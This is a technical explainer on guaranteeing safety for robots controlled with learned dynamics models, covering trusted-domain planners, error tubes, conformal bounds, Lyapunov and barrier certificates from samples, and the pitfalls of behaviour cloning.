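- The robot arm has seven joints. It had 2,475 training points from expert movements and small random variations on them, and 25 runs.

The table gives the largest distance from the plan during a run, averaged over the runs, with the worst run in parentheses.

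| | Two-dimensional system | Quadrotor | Arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed bound ε | 0.215 | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| LMTD-RRT with feedback | 0.099 (0.199) | 0.003 (0.008) | 0.010 (0.038) |
| LMTD-RRT without feedback | 12.84 (20.92) | 0.020 (0.040) | 0.036 (0.142) |
| Ordinary RRT with feedback | 8.75 (15.21) | 10.59 (153.26) | 0.090 (1.265) |
| Ordinary RRT without feedback | 10.39 (15.31) | 4.29 (12.99) | 0.076 (0.282) |

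With feedback, LMTD-RRT stayed within its bound every time. (For the quadrotor's worst run, the paper's text gives 0.011 instead of 0.008, but both are far below ε.) The ordinary RRT did badly even though, on the first two systems, it was also tested with a model trained on all the data, and only the better of its two results counted.

Feedback more than doubled the average error of the ordinary RRT's quadrotor plans, because the controller calculates its corrections from the learned model and those plans left the region where the model is accurate. If g₁ has the wrong size or sign there, the correction pushes the robot further from the plan, and the next correction is larger. In the two-dimensional system, the LMTD-RRT plans stayed near the data, but without feedback the robot drifted out of the trusted domain and diverged.

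The arm best shows how a trusted domain reduces the training data needed. Its states and inputs together have 14 dimensions, far too many to cover evenly, but a few thousand points were enough because D only had to surround a handful of expert movements. As a result, only movements similar to those can be planned for the arm.

Knuth and colleagues also ran tests with obstacles. The quadrotor followed 500 plans and the arm followed 20, all without a collision. The arm's worst deviation was 0.107 against a bound of 0.111, which left little margin if the estimate of L was too low. The arm's collision check was also weaker than the theory requires, because it tested only random configurations within ε of the plan.

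### What the guarantee requires

The true dynamics have to be deterministic. If noise gives two different outcomes for the same state and input, the slope between them is infinite, and so is the estimate of L.

Requiring as many inputs as state variables rules out most vehicles, even the altitude drone, which has two state variables and one input. The drone's next altitude depends only on its present altitude and speed, so no thrust can correct an altitude error within one step.

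Finally, the guarantee is probabilistic because the planner needs valid estimates of three Lipschitz constants, L, L₀ and L₁. Knuth and colleagues set the confidence for each at ρ = 0.975, which gives ρ³ ≈ 0.93 confidence that all three are valid. If they are, every plan is safe for all time. The remaining 7% is not a failure rate for individual plans, because an estimate of L that is too low voids the guarantee for all of them. The 0.93 figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, as "Testing the smoothness assumption" explains.

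### Robots with fewer inputs than state variables

*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) drops the one-step correction. It requires only that some controller can make deviations from a plan decay exponentially at a rate λ, which is a form of incremental stability.

The deviation, measured by ordinary distance, may not shrink at every moment. For example, if the altitude drone is at rest and 1 metre too low, one step at the full thrust of 30 newtons leaves it 1 metre too low but climbing at about 1 metre per second. Its ordinary distance from the target state has grown, but the Lyapunov function from the first section, 74.6d² + 32.0dv + 11.1v², has dropped from 74.6 to 53.6 because the drone is now moving toits target height. A *contraction metric* also weighs errors against each other, but it measures the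 gap between any two trajectories, not just the gap to one target. Chou and colleagues train one neural network to serve as the metric and, where necessary, another as the controller.

They also replace the single ε with a bound that varies in space. At each point it is the smallest value of L × distance + training error over all the data points, so it is low near points that the model fits well. Leaving out the distortion that the metric introduces, the deviation η from the plan then obeys

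rate of change of η ≤ −λη + L(s + η + c) + eᵢ

where s is the distance from the plan to data point i, eᵢ is the training error there, and c is the size of the feedback correction. Both η and c appear next to L because the true state and input are farther from the data than the plan if the robot is off course. If c is at most δη, the deviation shrinks at an effective rate of λ − L(1 + δ). This has to be positive if the bound on η is to settle down, which is the counterpart of L < 1.

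The metric's distortion multiplies L by a further factor, which is about 7.3 with the constants that Chou and colleagues report for a simulated quadrotor. The effective rate is then 0.09 − 0.15 = −0.06. The bound is still valid, but it slowly widens over the flight, whereas LMTD-RRT's never does. Long plans therefore become impossible even if the real deviation stays small.

As the search tree grows, the planner integrates this inequality along each branch to get a *tube* around the path that is narrow near good data and wide elsewhere. The planner rejects a branch if the tube touches an obstacle, or if the distance from the plan to the nearest data point exceeds r minus the sum of the tube radius and the largest feedback correction.

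Chou and colleagues compared this with four simpler planners in simulations of a car (four state variables), a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane (six) and a rope that a robot drags by one end (22). Each system has two inputs. The table shows how often the robot left its tube.

| Error bound, and whether the plan stays in D | Car, 50 tasks | Quadrotor, 65 tasks | Rope, 10 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
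| Varying bound, inside D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, inside D | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside D | 0, but no plan for 19 | no plan for any | 6 |
| Largest training error, may leave D | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Varying bound, may leave D | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The plans in the bottom row directly test smoothness without proximity. They used the same L as the successful plans, but L was estimated for D and was too low outside it. The two rows above it whose plans stay inside D show proximity without smoothness. Training errors don't limit the error between data points, so the tubes could be too narrow. For the quadrotor, applying the largest training error everywhere made the tubes too wide to fit inside D.

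Chou and colleagues could only use samples to check that their learned metric works throughout D. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes a formal proof of this property at every state in a large region for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Interval analysis bounds a formula over whole boxes of inputs, so it cannot bound the error f − g when f is unknown.

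### Noise and real robots

Noisy data make the estimated Lipschitz constant useless even when no two inputs are identical. If two readings differ by 0.01 because of noise, the slope between them is 1 when the inputs are 0.01 apart and 100 when they are 0.0001 apart. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) reports that, because of this problem, the 2021 method estimated an infinite Lipschitz constant for all three robots tested and could not produce any plans.

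They solved this by training another network, w(x, u), to predict the largest difference between the model and the noisy measurements at each state and input. They then used separate data to estimate how far the differences could exceed w anywhere in the trusted domain, and added that amount to w. Extending the bound from the planned path to the whole tube still requires a Lipschitz constant, but it is now a constant of learned functions, which the engineer can evaluate anywhere without noise. The method's assumptions about the real robot are that its noise is bounded and that the sampled differences represent the whole trusted domain.

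In hardware tests of this planner, a small CrazyFlie quadrotor flew 20 plans three times each among obstacles and always stayed inside its tubes. When it followed plans from an ordinary planner, it strayed so far off course that the safety cut-off ended every flight. A wheeled Clearpath Jackal drove eight plans three times each without hitting any barrels. When the planner checked only the path for collisions rather than the whole tube, 40% of the drives ended in a collision. The Jackal's planner also never chose a route over a patch of rough ground, where w was large, although it had no explicit instruction to avoid the patch.

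Since 2025, much of the work on this problem has used *conformal prediction* to bound the model's error. The engineer holds out some data from training and sorts the model's errors on it. If there are 999 such errors, a new error from the same distribution exceeds the 950th smallest with a probability of at most 5%. The argument requires the new error and the old ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a form of proximity in distribution. The argument needs no Lipschitz constant and allows noise of any shape.

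*Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines this with a contraction metric to compute a 95% tube for a simulated vertical-takeoff aircraft. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) adds hardware experiments. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how much operating conditions differ from those in the calibration data, and they hardly differed in the experiments.

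### Leaving the data, and planning from images

A robot cannot stay within a trusted domain if its only route to the goal leads through unrecorded states. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, let the robot leave the data temporarily and widen its tube while it is outside. They give calibration errors more weight the closer they are to the planned state and input. Each calibration point lowers the guaranteed probability in proportion to its weight and to how much the errors there differ from those at the planned point. To limit this loss, they assume that the distribution of errors changes by at most a constant times the distance. This is again a smoothness assumption, but on a distribution instead of a function, and its constant is also unknown.

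In simulation, a quadcopter with 12 state variables had to fly around a sphere surrounded by a layer of unfamiliar downward forces. It succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 when it used a planner that ignored model error. Replanning took about a fifth of a second, whereas the 2021 planner took minutes to find a path. In a test with a car that started outside the training data, the prediction errors at first exceeded the calculated bounds and fell within them only as the car collected new data. The guarantee also weakens each time the robot replans, because every new step adds a chance of failure.

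The trusted domain can also be set in a space that a network learns from data. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress camera images into short vectors and plan with a learned model of how those vectors change. Their trusted domain is an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration vectors, and the whole tube has to stay inside it. They tested this on simulated robots, with about 35 runs per task. In one task an arm had to move a cube without lifting it above 9 centimetres, and in another two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle.

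| Share of runs without a violation | Cube | Rope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tube inside the trusted domain | 94% | 100% |
| Trusted domain, no tube | 31% | 69% |
| Neither | 25% | 78% |

Keeping the path near the data made little difference on its own in these two tasks. Most of the safety came from leaving room for the model's errors. Nath and colleagues also had two real robot arms stretch a rope, but that version of the planner had no tubes or safety constraints, so the safety results come only from simulation.

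Images can also indicate where the model is likely to be wrong. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) divides combinations of camera view, speed and action into groups and calculates a separate error bound for each. A car that has driven on icy roads could then use a wider bound on an icy road it has never seen. This assumes ice is equally slippery everywhere. Marques and Berenson have so far tested the method only in simulation, on a simple system with a position and a velocity.

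*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) bounds the deviation from a whole plan directly, without bounding the error of single steps. The method runs plans on the real system for many sample tasks, records the largest deviation from the plan in each, and computes a conformal bound from these deviations. Any planner can then use the bound by enlarging the obstacles and shrinking the goal region by that amount. The method needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a trusted domain, but the probability in its guarantee is an average over tasks. If 95% of a robot's tasks are in open halls and 5% in narrow corridors, the robot could crash in every corridor and still satisfy a 95% guarantee.

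## Safety and stability conditions checked only at sampled points

The tubes in the previous section each protect one planned path. A certificate covers a whole region by proving that the closed loop will reach its target, or stay out of danger, from any starting state in that region. The proof needs an inequality to hold at every state in the region, but engineers can check it at only finitely many, whether by computation or from data. They use smoothness and proximity to extend the result to the states in between, much as they do for model error.

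### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

As the first section described, a Lyapunov function V proves convergence to the target if it falls at every step. V rarely falls from every state, because a motor of limited strength cannot always bring the machine back to the target. The engineer therefore looks for a *level set*, the set of states where V is at most some number c, in which V falls at every state except the target. A machine that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c. The level set is then part of the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the machine converges to the target. A larger c proves stability from more starting states.

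Barrier functions deal with safety, which is more than obeying the limits at the present moment. Suppose the altitude drone from the first section is 1 metre above the ground and falling at 10 metres per second. It has not crashed yet, but even full thrust would need about 2.5 metres to stop it. For a falling drone, the function

b = altitude − speed² / 40

is roughly the height that would remain after braking at full thrust. Here it is −1.5, so a crash is inevitable. At 5 metres per second it would be about +0.4, and the drone could still stop in time.

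A function b is a *control barrier function* if, at every state where b is at least zero, some permitted input achieves

b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · b(present state)

for a fixed α between 0 and 1. The value of b can then shrink by at most the fraction α in one step, and it never becomes negative. Schoellig and colleagues describe how to use such a function as a *safety filter*. Whenever a policy proposes an input that would break the inequality, the filter applies the closest input that satisfies it. They add that barrier functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems, which is a reason to learn them from data.

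### A margin at each sample

Suppose a system has one state variable x with its target at 0, and let V be the distance from the target. An engineer wants to show that c(x), the change in V over one step from x, is negative for every x between 1 and 2. The engineer tests ten values of x, 1.05, 1.15 and so on up to 1.95, and finds that V drops by at least 0.2 at each of them.

If c has a Lipschitz constant of 4, then at a distance d from a tested state

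c(x) ≤ −0.2 + 4d

This is at most zero as long as d is at most 0.05, and no state between 1 and 2 is farther than that from a tested one. V therefore cannot rise anywhere in the interval. (To show that it strictly falls, the engineer needs a margin slightly above 0.2.)

Now suppose the constant is really 8. The ten tests could give exactly the same results, but halfway between two tested states c could be as high as −0.2 + 8 × 0.05 = +0.2. A system that starts at 1.10 could then move to 1.30, which is also halfway between two tested states, and on to 1.50, 1.70, 1.90 and 2.10. It would leave the interval without landing on a tested state. To rule this out, the engineer would need either a margin of 0.4 or twenty evenly spaced samples instead of ten.

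In general, the margin has to be at least L times the dispersion of the samples. Multiplying V by ten does not help, because it makes both the margin and L ten times larger.

### Barrier functions from expert demonstrations

In 2020, Robey, Hu and colleagues applied this argument in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* to a system with known dynamics but no known barrier function. Their data were the states and inputs recorded at each moment while an expert behaved safely.

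Safe demonstrations contain no failures, so a function that is positive everywhere would fit them. Robey and colleagues therefore draw a ball of radius ε around every recorded state and add artificial "unsafe" points in a thin layer around the union of these balls. They then look for a smooth function h that meets three conditions:

- At recorded states well inside the union, h is at least γ_safe.
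- At the artificial points, h is at most −γ_unsafe.
- At every recorded state, the expert's input satisfies the barrier inequality with γ_dyn to spare.

Each margin limits how far apart the points can be. Let L_h be a Lipschitz constant of h, and let L_q be a Lipschitz constant of the amount by which the barrier inequality holds. Then ε can be at most the smaller of γ_safe/L_h and γ_dyn/L_q, and every point in the layer must be closer than γ_unsafe/L_h to an artificial point. Under these conditions, h is negative throughout the layer, so the certified region lies inside the union of balls. The input from a nearby recording also satisfies the barrier inequality everywhere in that union.

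These demands can conflict. In the two-dimensional test by Robey and colleagues, the margins γ_safe and γ_unsafe were 0.1 and 0.3, and the spacings were 0.0167 for the recorded states and 0.0333 for the artificial points. If the condition on γ_safe applied to every recorded state, h would have to drop by 0.4 between some points only 0.05 apart, which takes a slope of 8. But the limit on ε allows a slope of at most 6 at those recorded states. Robey and colleagues solve this by exempting recorded states in a buffer zone from the condition on γ_safe. In the test, the remaining states were about 0.167 from the nearest artificial points, so a slope of 2.4 could be enough.

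All the conditions in this test were checked and found to hold. But each local Lipschitz constant was estimated from the slope at the sample, which could miss a steeper slope elsewhere in that sample's ball. The certified region was also only a ring around the demonstrations, far smaller than the true safe region.

Their second test had two simulated aircraft, with six state variables in total, that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One set of demonstrations came from a controller that already used a hand-derived barrier function, and the other from people steering both aircraft in a browser game. In simulation, a neural network trained on either set kept the aircraft apart from every starting position tried, including head-on approaches. The barrier inequality involves the slope of h, so L_q depends on how fast that slope changes. Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound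 this rate for a neural network except by sampling. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* has since derived such bounds for one class of networks.

The method can use sparser recordings when the expert steers firmly away from danger, because this leaves a larger margin in the barrier inequality than travelling along the edge of the safe region.

### Growing a safe region on a grid

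With unknown dynamics, the engineer also has to allow for errors in the learned model. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, do this with a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted next state μ and an uncertainty σ. They test the Lyapunov condition on a grid in which no state is farther than τ from a grid point. At each grid point inside the level set, they require

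predicted drop in V > L_V·β·σ + L_Δ·τ

The first term on the right covers the model's error, which is at most βσ if the statistical assumptions hold. L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V and converts an error in the next state into an error in V. The second term covers the gaps in the grid, where

L_Δ = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V

L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. If the state moves by τ, the control input from the policy changes by up to L_π·τ, so state and input together move by up to (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then moves by up to L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state changes by up to L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)τ. V at the present state also changes by up to L_V·τ, which accounts for the final L_V.

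For example, suppose L_V = L_f = 1, L_π = 5, β = 2, σ = 0.03 and τ = 0.01. The predicted drop must then exceed 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13. A steeper policy needs a finer grid, even if the machine's dynamics are very smooth.

The grid points are not measurements. Refining the grid costs only computing time (although this grows exponentially with the number of state variables), whereas reducing σ requires new data from the machine. Berkenkamp and colleagues collect these data without leaving the region they have certified:

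1. They improve the policy using the current model.
2. They find the largest level set in which every grid point passes the test.
3. Among the states and inputs whose worst-case outcome stays inside this level set, they choose the one with the most uncertain outcome and try it on the machine.
4. They add the result to the data and start again.

As σ shrinks, more grid points pass the check and the level set can grow. The procedure needs an initial policy that already stabilizes the system in a small region around the target.

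Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The motor was too weak to recover the rod beyond a certain angle. Their starting model assumed too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The rod never fell during learning.

The test did not fully meet the theorem's conditions because Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the theoretical β too conservative and fixed it at 2. This value makes the decrease likely at each state separately, but not at all states simultaneously. With thousands of grid points, a small chance of error at each one can add up to a large chance that at least one is wrong.

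### Testing stability without a model

The η-testing method of Yang and colleagues does not use a fitted model. Their data give the state's rate of change under the recorded inputs. As the first section described, each measurement confines the unknown rate of change under the policy's own input to a ball, so the true value lies where all the balls overlap. η-testing searches this overlap for the value that makes V rise fastest, or fall slowest, and η is the resulting rate of change of V. If η is negative, V falls at that state under any dynamics consistent with the measurements and the Lipschitz constants. The search is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. To test for instability, Yang and colleagues instead find the smallest rate of change of V and check that it is positive.

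The experiments covered a simulated oscillator, a model of a car's steering and a pendulum. The oscillator experiment used 10,000 random states, and the other two used the same sampling procedure. In each case the method correctly identified one stable and one unstable policy. Another experiment let the pendulum swing freely without friction and used its energy as V. The energy stays constant, so the true rate of change of V is zero, and neither test was conclusive.

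Proximity was unusually good in these tests because the recorded inputs came from the policy under test, plus random noise of at most 0.01. The data therefore included almost exactly the policy's own input at every recorded state. A log from a different policy would give larger balls and could leave many states undecided.

Yang and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the same data, as the smallest values that fit neighbouring measurements. If the real dynamics are steeper somewhere between the measurements, the balls are too small. They ran the test only at recorded states and acknowledge that this does not rigorously prove stability, because V could still rise at a state outside the data set. Requiring η to be below zero by a margin of L times the dispersion would rule this out, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the rate at which V changes along the closed loop.

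### When no certificate has enough margin

A larger margin permits sparser samples, but the system may not allow one. For example, a frictionless pendulum that starts near the bottom always stays near it, so it is stable in the basic sense. But its energy never falls, so an energy-based certificate has no margin, and no finite amount of data could prove stability by this argument.

Every Lyapunov function has a similar problem close to the target, because V can't drop by more than its current value. Suppose each step moves a system 10% closer to its target, V is the distance x from the target, and the engineer can show only that the change in V has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.5. V drops by 0.1x, so a sample at x covers states up to 0.1x/0.5 = 0.2x away. This distance shrinks from 0.2 at x = 1 to 0.002 at x = 0.01, and no finite number of samples can cover every state near the target.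 Engineers therefore need a different argument for a small neighbourhood of the target, such as one based on a linear approximation of the dynamics.

For barrier functions, the difficulty is at the boundary of the safe set. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) learn both a safe set and its barrier function from recorded transitions. They point out that their margin rules out any set in which a state on the boundary moves to another boundary state. Such a set can be safe, but the method can certify only sets whose boundary states move strictly inward.

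When the margin is too small, an engineer can collect denser data, look for a smoother certificate, prove a smaller L, or accept a smaller certified region. Shen (2025), in *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, instead relaxes the condition by learning a Lyapunov function V from noisy trajectories and allowing a controlled number of violations. This is practical for noisy data, but if V may rise even at some recorded states, the margin argument cannot rule out a rise between them.

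### Putting samples where the margin is small

Recent methods save samples by not using the same spacing everywhere. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use the fact that a state deep inside the safe set can lose much of its barrier value in one step and still be safe. With the sign convention used here, they check at each sample that

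b(next) ≥ 0.8·b(present) + 0.01

but try to prove only that b(next) ≥ 0.6·b(present) everywhere. The difference, 0.01 + 0.2·b, is the margin, and it grows with depth. With their Lipschitz constants, a sample near the edge covers a radius of 0.0034, while one at the deepest point, where b is about 1, covers about 0.06.

In a simulated system with two state variables, this reduced the number of samples from 2.8 million to 274,000, and the check took 15 seconds. Proving only b(next) ≥ 0.2·b(present) took 112,000 samples. The proof needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, but the simple estimation method the paper suggests, taking the steepest slope between many random pairs of states, gives only a lower bound.

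Strong and colleagues adapt the margin to the local spacing of the data. They connect the recorded states into triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions) and make the barrier function linear on each one. The margin for each triangle is the steepest slope of the barrier, times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, times the triangle's longest side. The triangles can therefore be large where the condition holds easily. In a two-dimensional nonlinear example with a Lipschitz constant of 4.05, they used 10,201 transitions on a grid with spacing 0.02. The longest side of each triangle was about 0.028, so the margin was 0.115 times the barrier's steepest slope. The resulting safe set was larger than the one from a simple Lyapunov function and the exact equations.

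*Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) needs dense demonstrations only near the edge of a "funnel", a time-varying region that the state must not leave. Because the region changes, the samples must be close together in time as well as in state. For systems whose dynamics scale with the size of the state, *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) needs samples that cover only the unit sphere, but it too estimates the Lipschitz constants of the unknown dynamics from data.

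### Proofs that cover every point of a model

When the dynamics are available as a formula or a neural network, software can check a whole region without relying on samples. A *branch-and-bound* program divides the region into boxes and calculates an upper bound on the change in V over each box. If the bound is negative, the box needs no further checking. Otherwise the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes, so most of the computation happens where the margin is small. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* reports that bounds on second and third derivatives, together with graphics processors, made this much faster in six simulated systems. The amount of computation still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

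*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal, a program that can prove inequalities over continuous regions. dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a region for a neural network that keeps an iron ball hovering in a simulated magnetic field. The proof describes the closed loop by combining measured data with a chosen set of functions, so it depends on those functions being able to represent the ball's actual dynamics.

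The same caution applies to a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The task is to prove that a neural-network controller stabilises a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, but the quadrotor's dynamics are modelled by a small neural network fitted to approximate the real equations. A successful proof covers the points between samples, but it applies to the fitted network rather than the real equations.

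Extending such a proof to the real machine requires the model-error bound ε from earlier sections. The true next state is within ε of the predicted one, so V there is at most L_V·ε higher than predicted. If L_V is 2 and ε is 0.1, V has to fall by more than 0.2 on the model at every state in the region. The software can check that inequality exactly, but ε still depends on how smooth the model's error is and how close the region is to the training data.

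## Controllers copied from demonstrations

A certificate can prove that a policy is safe, but someone has to supply the policy, and copying an expert is often the easiest way to get one. The expert can be a person with a joystick or a program too slow to run on the machine, like the MPC program for the altitude drone. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest copying method, the engineer records which control input the expert chose in each state and trains a policy to choose the same input in that state.

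This is ordinary curve fitting, but the usual test of a good fit can mislead. Further expert runs test the policy only in states that the expert reaches, and in a closed loop the policy's own errors can take the machine to other states. (Planning with a learned dynamics model has a similar problem, which "When the controller leaves its training data" covers.)

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, compare two quantities for runs of H steps:

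- The *training error* is the distance between the policy's input and the expert's, averaged over new runs of the expert and added up over the H steps.
- The *execution error* is the average extra cost of the policy's own runs compared with the expert's. The cost at each step depends on the state and the input, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

For tasks with a finite list of actions, such as chess moves, older theory shows that the execution error grows at most polynomially with H. This result requires the imitator to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. A policy that outputs a thrust will almost never match the expert to the last decimal. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example where n exact samples reduce the average error to 1/n, but the chance of an exact match stays at zero. A copied controller is therefore slightly wrong at every step, and its execution error depends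 on how the machine responds to these small errors.

### Incremental stability

A system is *incrementally stable* if the effect of a small disturbance on later states fades with time. In the exponential version, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and inputs u and u′, satisfy

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + the sum over k = 1, …, t of Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

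For example, the system with next state 0.5x + u has C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. If one input is off by 0.1, the following states are off by 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2.

The dynamics are *open-loop stable* if this inequality holds for inputs fixed in advance. The altitude drone is not open-loop stable, because two drones at different heights stay at different heights under the same thrust. A closed loop is incrementally stable if the inequality holds while the policy is running, with u as an extra input added to the policy's own. A good policy can make the drone's closed loop incrementally stable.

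If the learned policy has a Lipschitz constant of L and forms an incrementally stable closed loop, then

execution error ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × training error

With C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and L = 3, the factor is 10, however long the run.

The bound comes from comparing runs in which the expert controls the machine at first and the learned policy then takes over. A run with the handover at step 10 and one with the handover at step 11 are identical until step 10, when the first uses the policy's input and the second uses the expert's. The difference between these inputs, e, arises in a state that the expert reached, so it is part of the training error. From then on, the policy controls both runs, and the stable closed loop shrinks the gap between them. The gaps in the state add up to at most Ce/(1 − ρ), and those in the policy's later inputs to at most L times that. Together, these gaps and e change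 the cost by at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × e. Moving the handover from the end of the run to the beginning, one step at a time, turns an expert run into a policy run, and adding up the changes in cost gives the bound.

The loop must be stable under the learned policy. If it is known to be stable only under the expert, the learned policy's error acts as a disturbance to the expert's loop. The machine then stays within Cε/(1 − ρ) of the expert's run if the error is at most ε at every state the learned policy reaches. A small training error does not ensure this bound on the error at those states.

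### Limiting the policy's slope or requiring stability

In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) bound the error at every state in a region. They fit a policy to the demonstrations, requiring its Lipschitz constant to be at most α. If the expert's constant is α* and every state in the region is within δ of a recorded one, the trivial bound from earlier limits the error in the region to (α + α*)δ plus the error at the recorded states. They also calculate how likely a given number of demonstrations is to achieve a given δ. Their demonstrations start at random states throughout a ball around the target, so enough of them will fill the ball. If the resulting error is small enough, the machine stays in the ball and settles near the target.

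A smaller α makes the policy less sensitive to faulty sensors, since a sensor error of ζ changes the control input by at most αζ. But a policy with α below the expert's constant, α*, cannot follow the expert where the expert's policy is steepest. In 2021 simulations of a vehicle, α* was 0.51. A policy with α = 1 copied the expert exactly, while one with α = 0.1 tracked a reference path poorly. With sensor errors of up to 0.5, the policy with α = 1 got worse and the one with α = 0.1 hardly changed. The guarantee also requires data throughout the region and a value for α*, which nobody knows for a human expert.

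Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, instead require the learned policy itself to form an incrementally stable loop. They describe the degree of stability by a number a, which is 1 if deviations decay exponentially and larger if they decay more slowly. For a policy with q parameters, the number of demonstrations that guarantees an error of ε in execution is proportional to

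q · H^(2a − 2/a) / ε^(2a)

With a = 1, the number of demonstrations required does not depend on the length of the run, but with a = 2, doubling the length requires eight times as many. One system with a = 2 approaches its target at a rate proportional to the square of the remaining distance, so small deviations persist for a long time.

Tu and colleagues show with an example why they need the stability requirement. Two quantities double at every step unless the controller cancels them, and the expert cancels both. Suppose only one run in m starts with the second quantity away from zero, and the engineer records m demonstrations. For large m, there is about a 37% chance that none of the demonstrations starts that way. Behaviour cloning can then fit the data perfectly with a policy that ignores the second quantity. If a later run under that policy starts with the second quantity at 1, the quantity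 exceeds a million after 20 steps.

They also tested imitation in 2021 on a simulated system with ten state variables, using 250 demonstrations of 100 steps. The cloned policy typically ended 0.34 from the expert's final state in the most stable version and 2.07 from it in the least stable. Adding a penalty for unstable behaviour reduced these distances to 0.15 and 1.90. On a simulated four-legged robot, they left the requirement out because it was hard to enforce and had seemed unnecessary in practice with enough data.

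Their theory assumes known dynamics, so that one can check whether a policy stabilises the machine. In most imitation problems the dynamics are unknown, and the demonstrations may not contain enough information to make up for that.

### Two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this gap can be very harmful even under favourable conditions. In their family of problems, the expert is deterministic, the expert and the dynamics are both smooth (Lipschitz with bounded second derivatives), and both the open loop and the expert's closed loop are exponentially incrementally stable.

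The theorem applies to imitators that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. A simple policy uses only the current state. Its average output has a Lipschitz constant of at most L and second derivatives of at most M, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. Let εₙ be the training error that n demonstrations allow, up to a constant. Then for every learning method that returns simple policies, there is a problem in the family on which its expected execution error is at least a constant times

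the smaller of 1.05^H · εₙ and 1/(ML²)

Over 100 steps, or five seconds for a controller that makes 20 decisions a second, 1.05^H grows to about 131. The result applies to any method of learning from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function, as long as the learner can't test actions on the machine.

The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of its parameter, the core of the construction has two state variables, x and y, and two inputs, u and v:

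| | Next x | Next y | Expert's u | Expert's v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.3x |
| System B | −0.95x + 0.3y + u | 0.6y + v | 0.95x − 0.3y | 0 |

Both systems are stable without control. In system A, x would grow by 20% per step on its own, but a positive x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back.

Each expert brings x to zero in one step and shrinks y by 40%. If a demonstration starts at x = 0, x stays at zero, and the recording shows u = −0.3y and v = 0 in both systems. It doesn't show how the expert would respond to a nonzero x.

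An imitator that has copied this behaviour uses u = ax − 0.3y, where a is a guess. The next x is then (1.2 + a)x in system A and (−0.95 + a)x in system B. In system A, deviations shrink only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes deviations grow by 7.5% per step in either system. Copying the term −0.3y has removed the effect of y on x that kept system A stable.

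There must also be an initial error to grow, so the full construction starts half of the demonstrations in a separate region of states. There the expert's input follows a complicated curve that takes the machine to exactly x = 0. An imitator with finitely many demonstrations misses this curve by about εₙ, so it arrives with a small nonzero x.

The bound on second derivatives makes the policy nearly linear close to the origin, so the policy cannot use one value of a at some small distances and another value at others. The imitator could also apply no control instead of copying −0.3y. This is safe in both systems, but it makes the imitator's inputs wrong along the expert's own path. The cap exists because of this option. A policy that departs from the expert enough to avoid the instability has an error of at least the order of 1/(ML²).

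Simulations on the full construction support this. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its cost in execution rose. Purely random inputs produced larger errors at first but eventually outperformed all the learned policies, because the stable dynamics kept the errors from accumulating.

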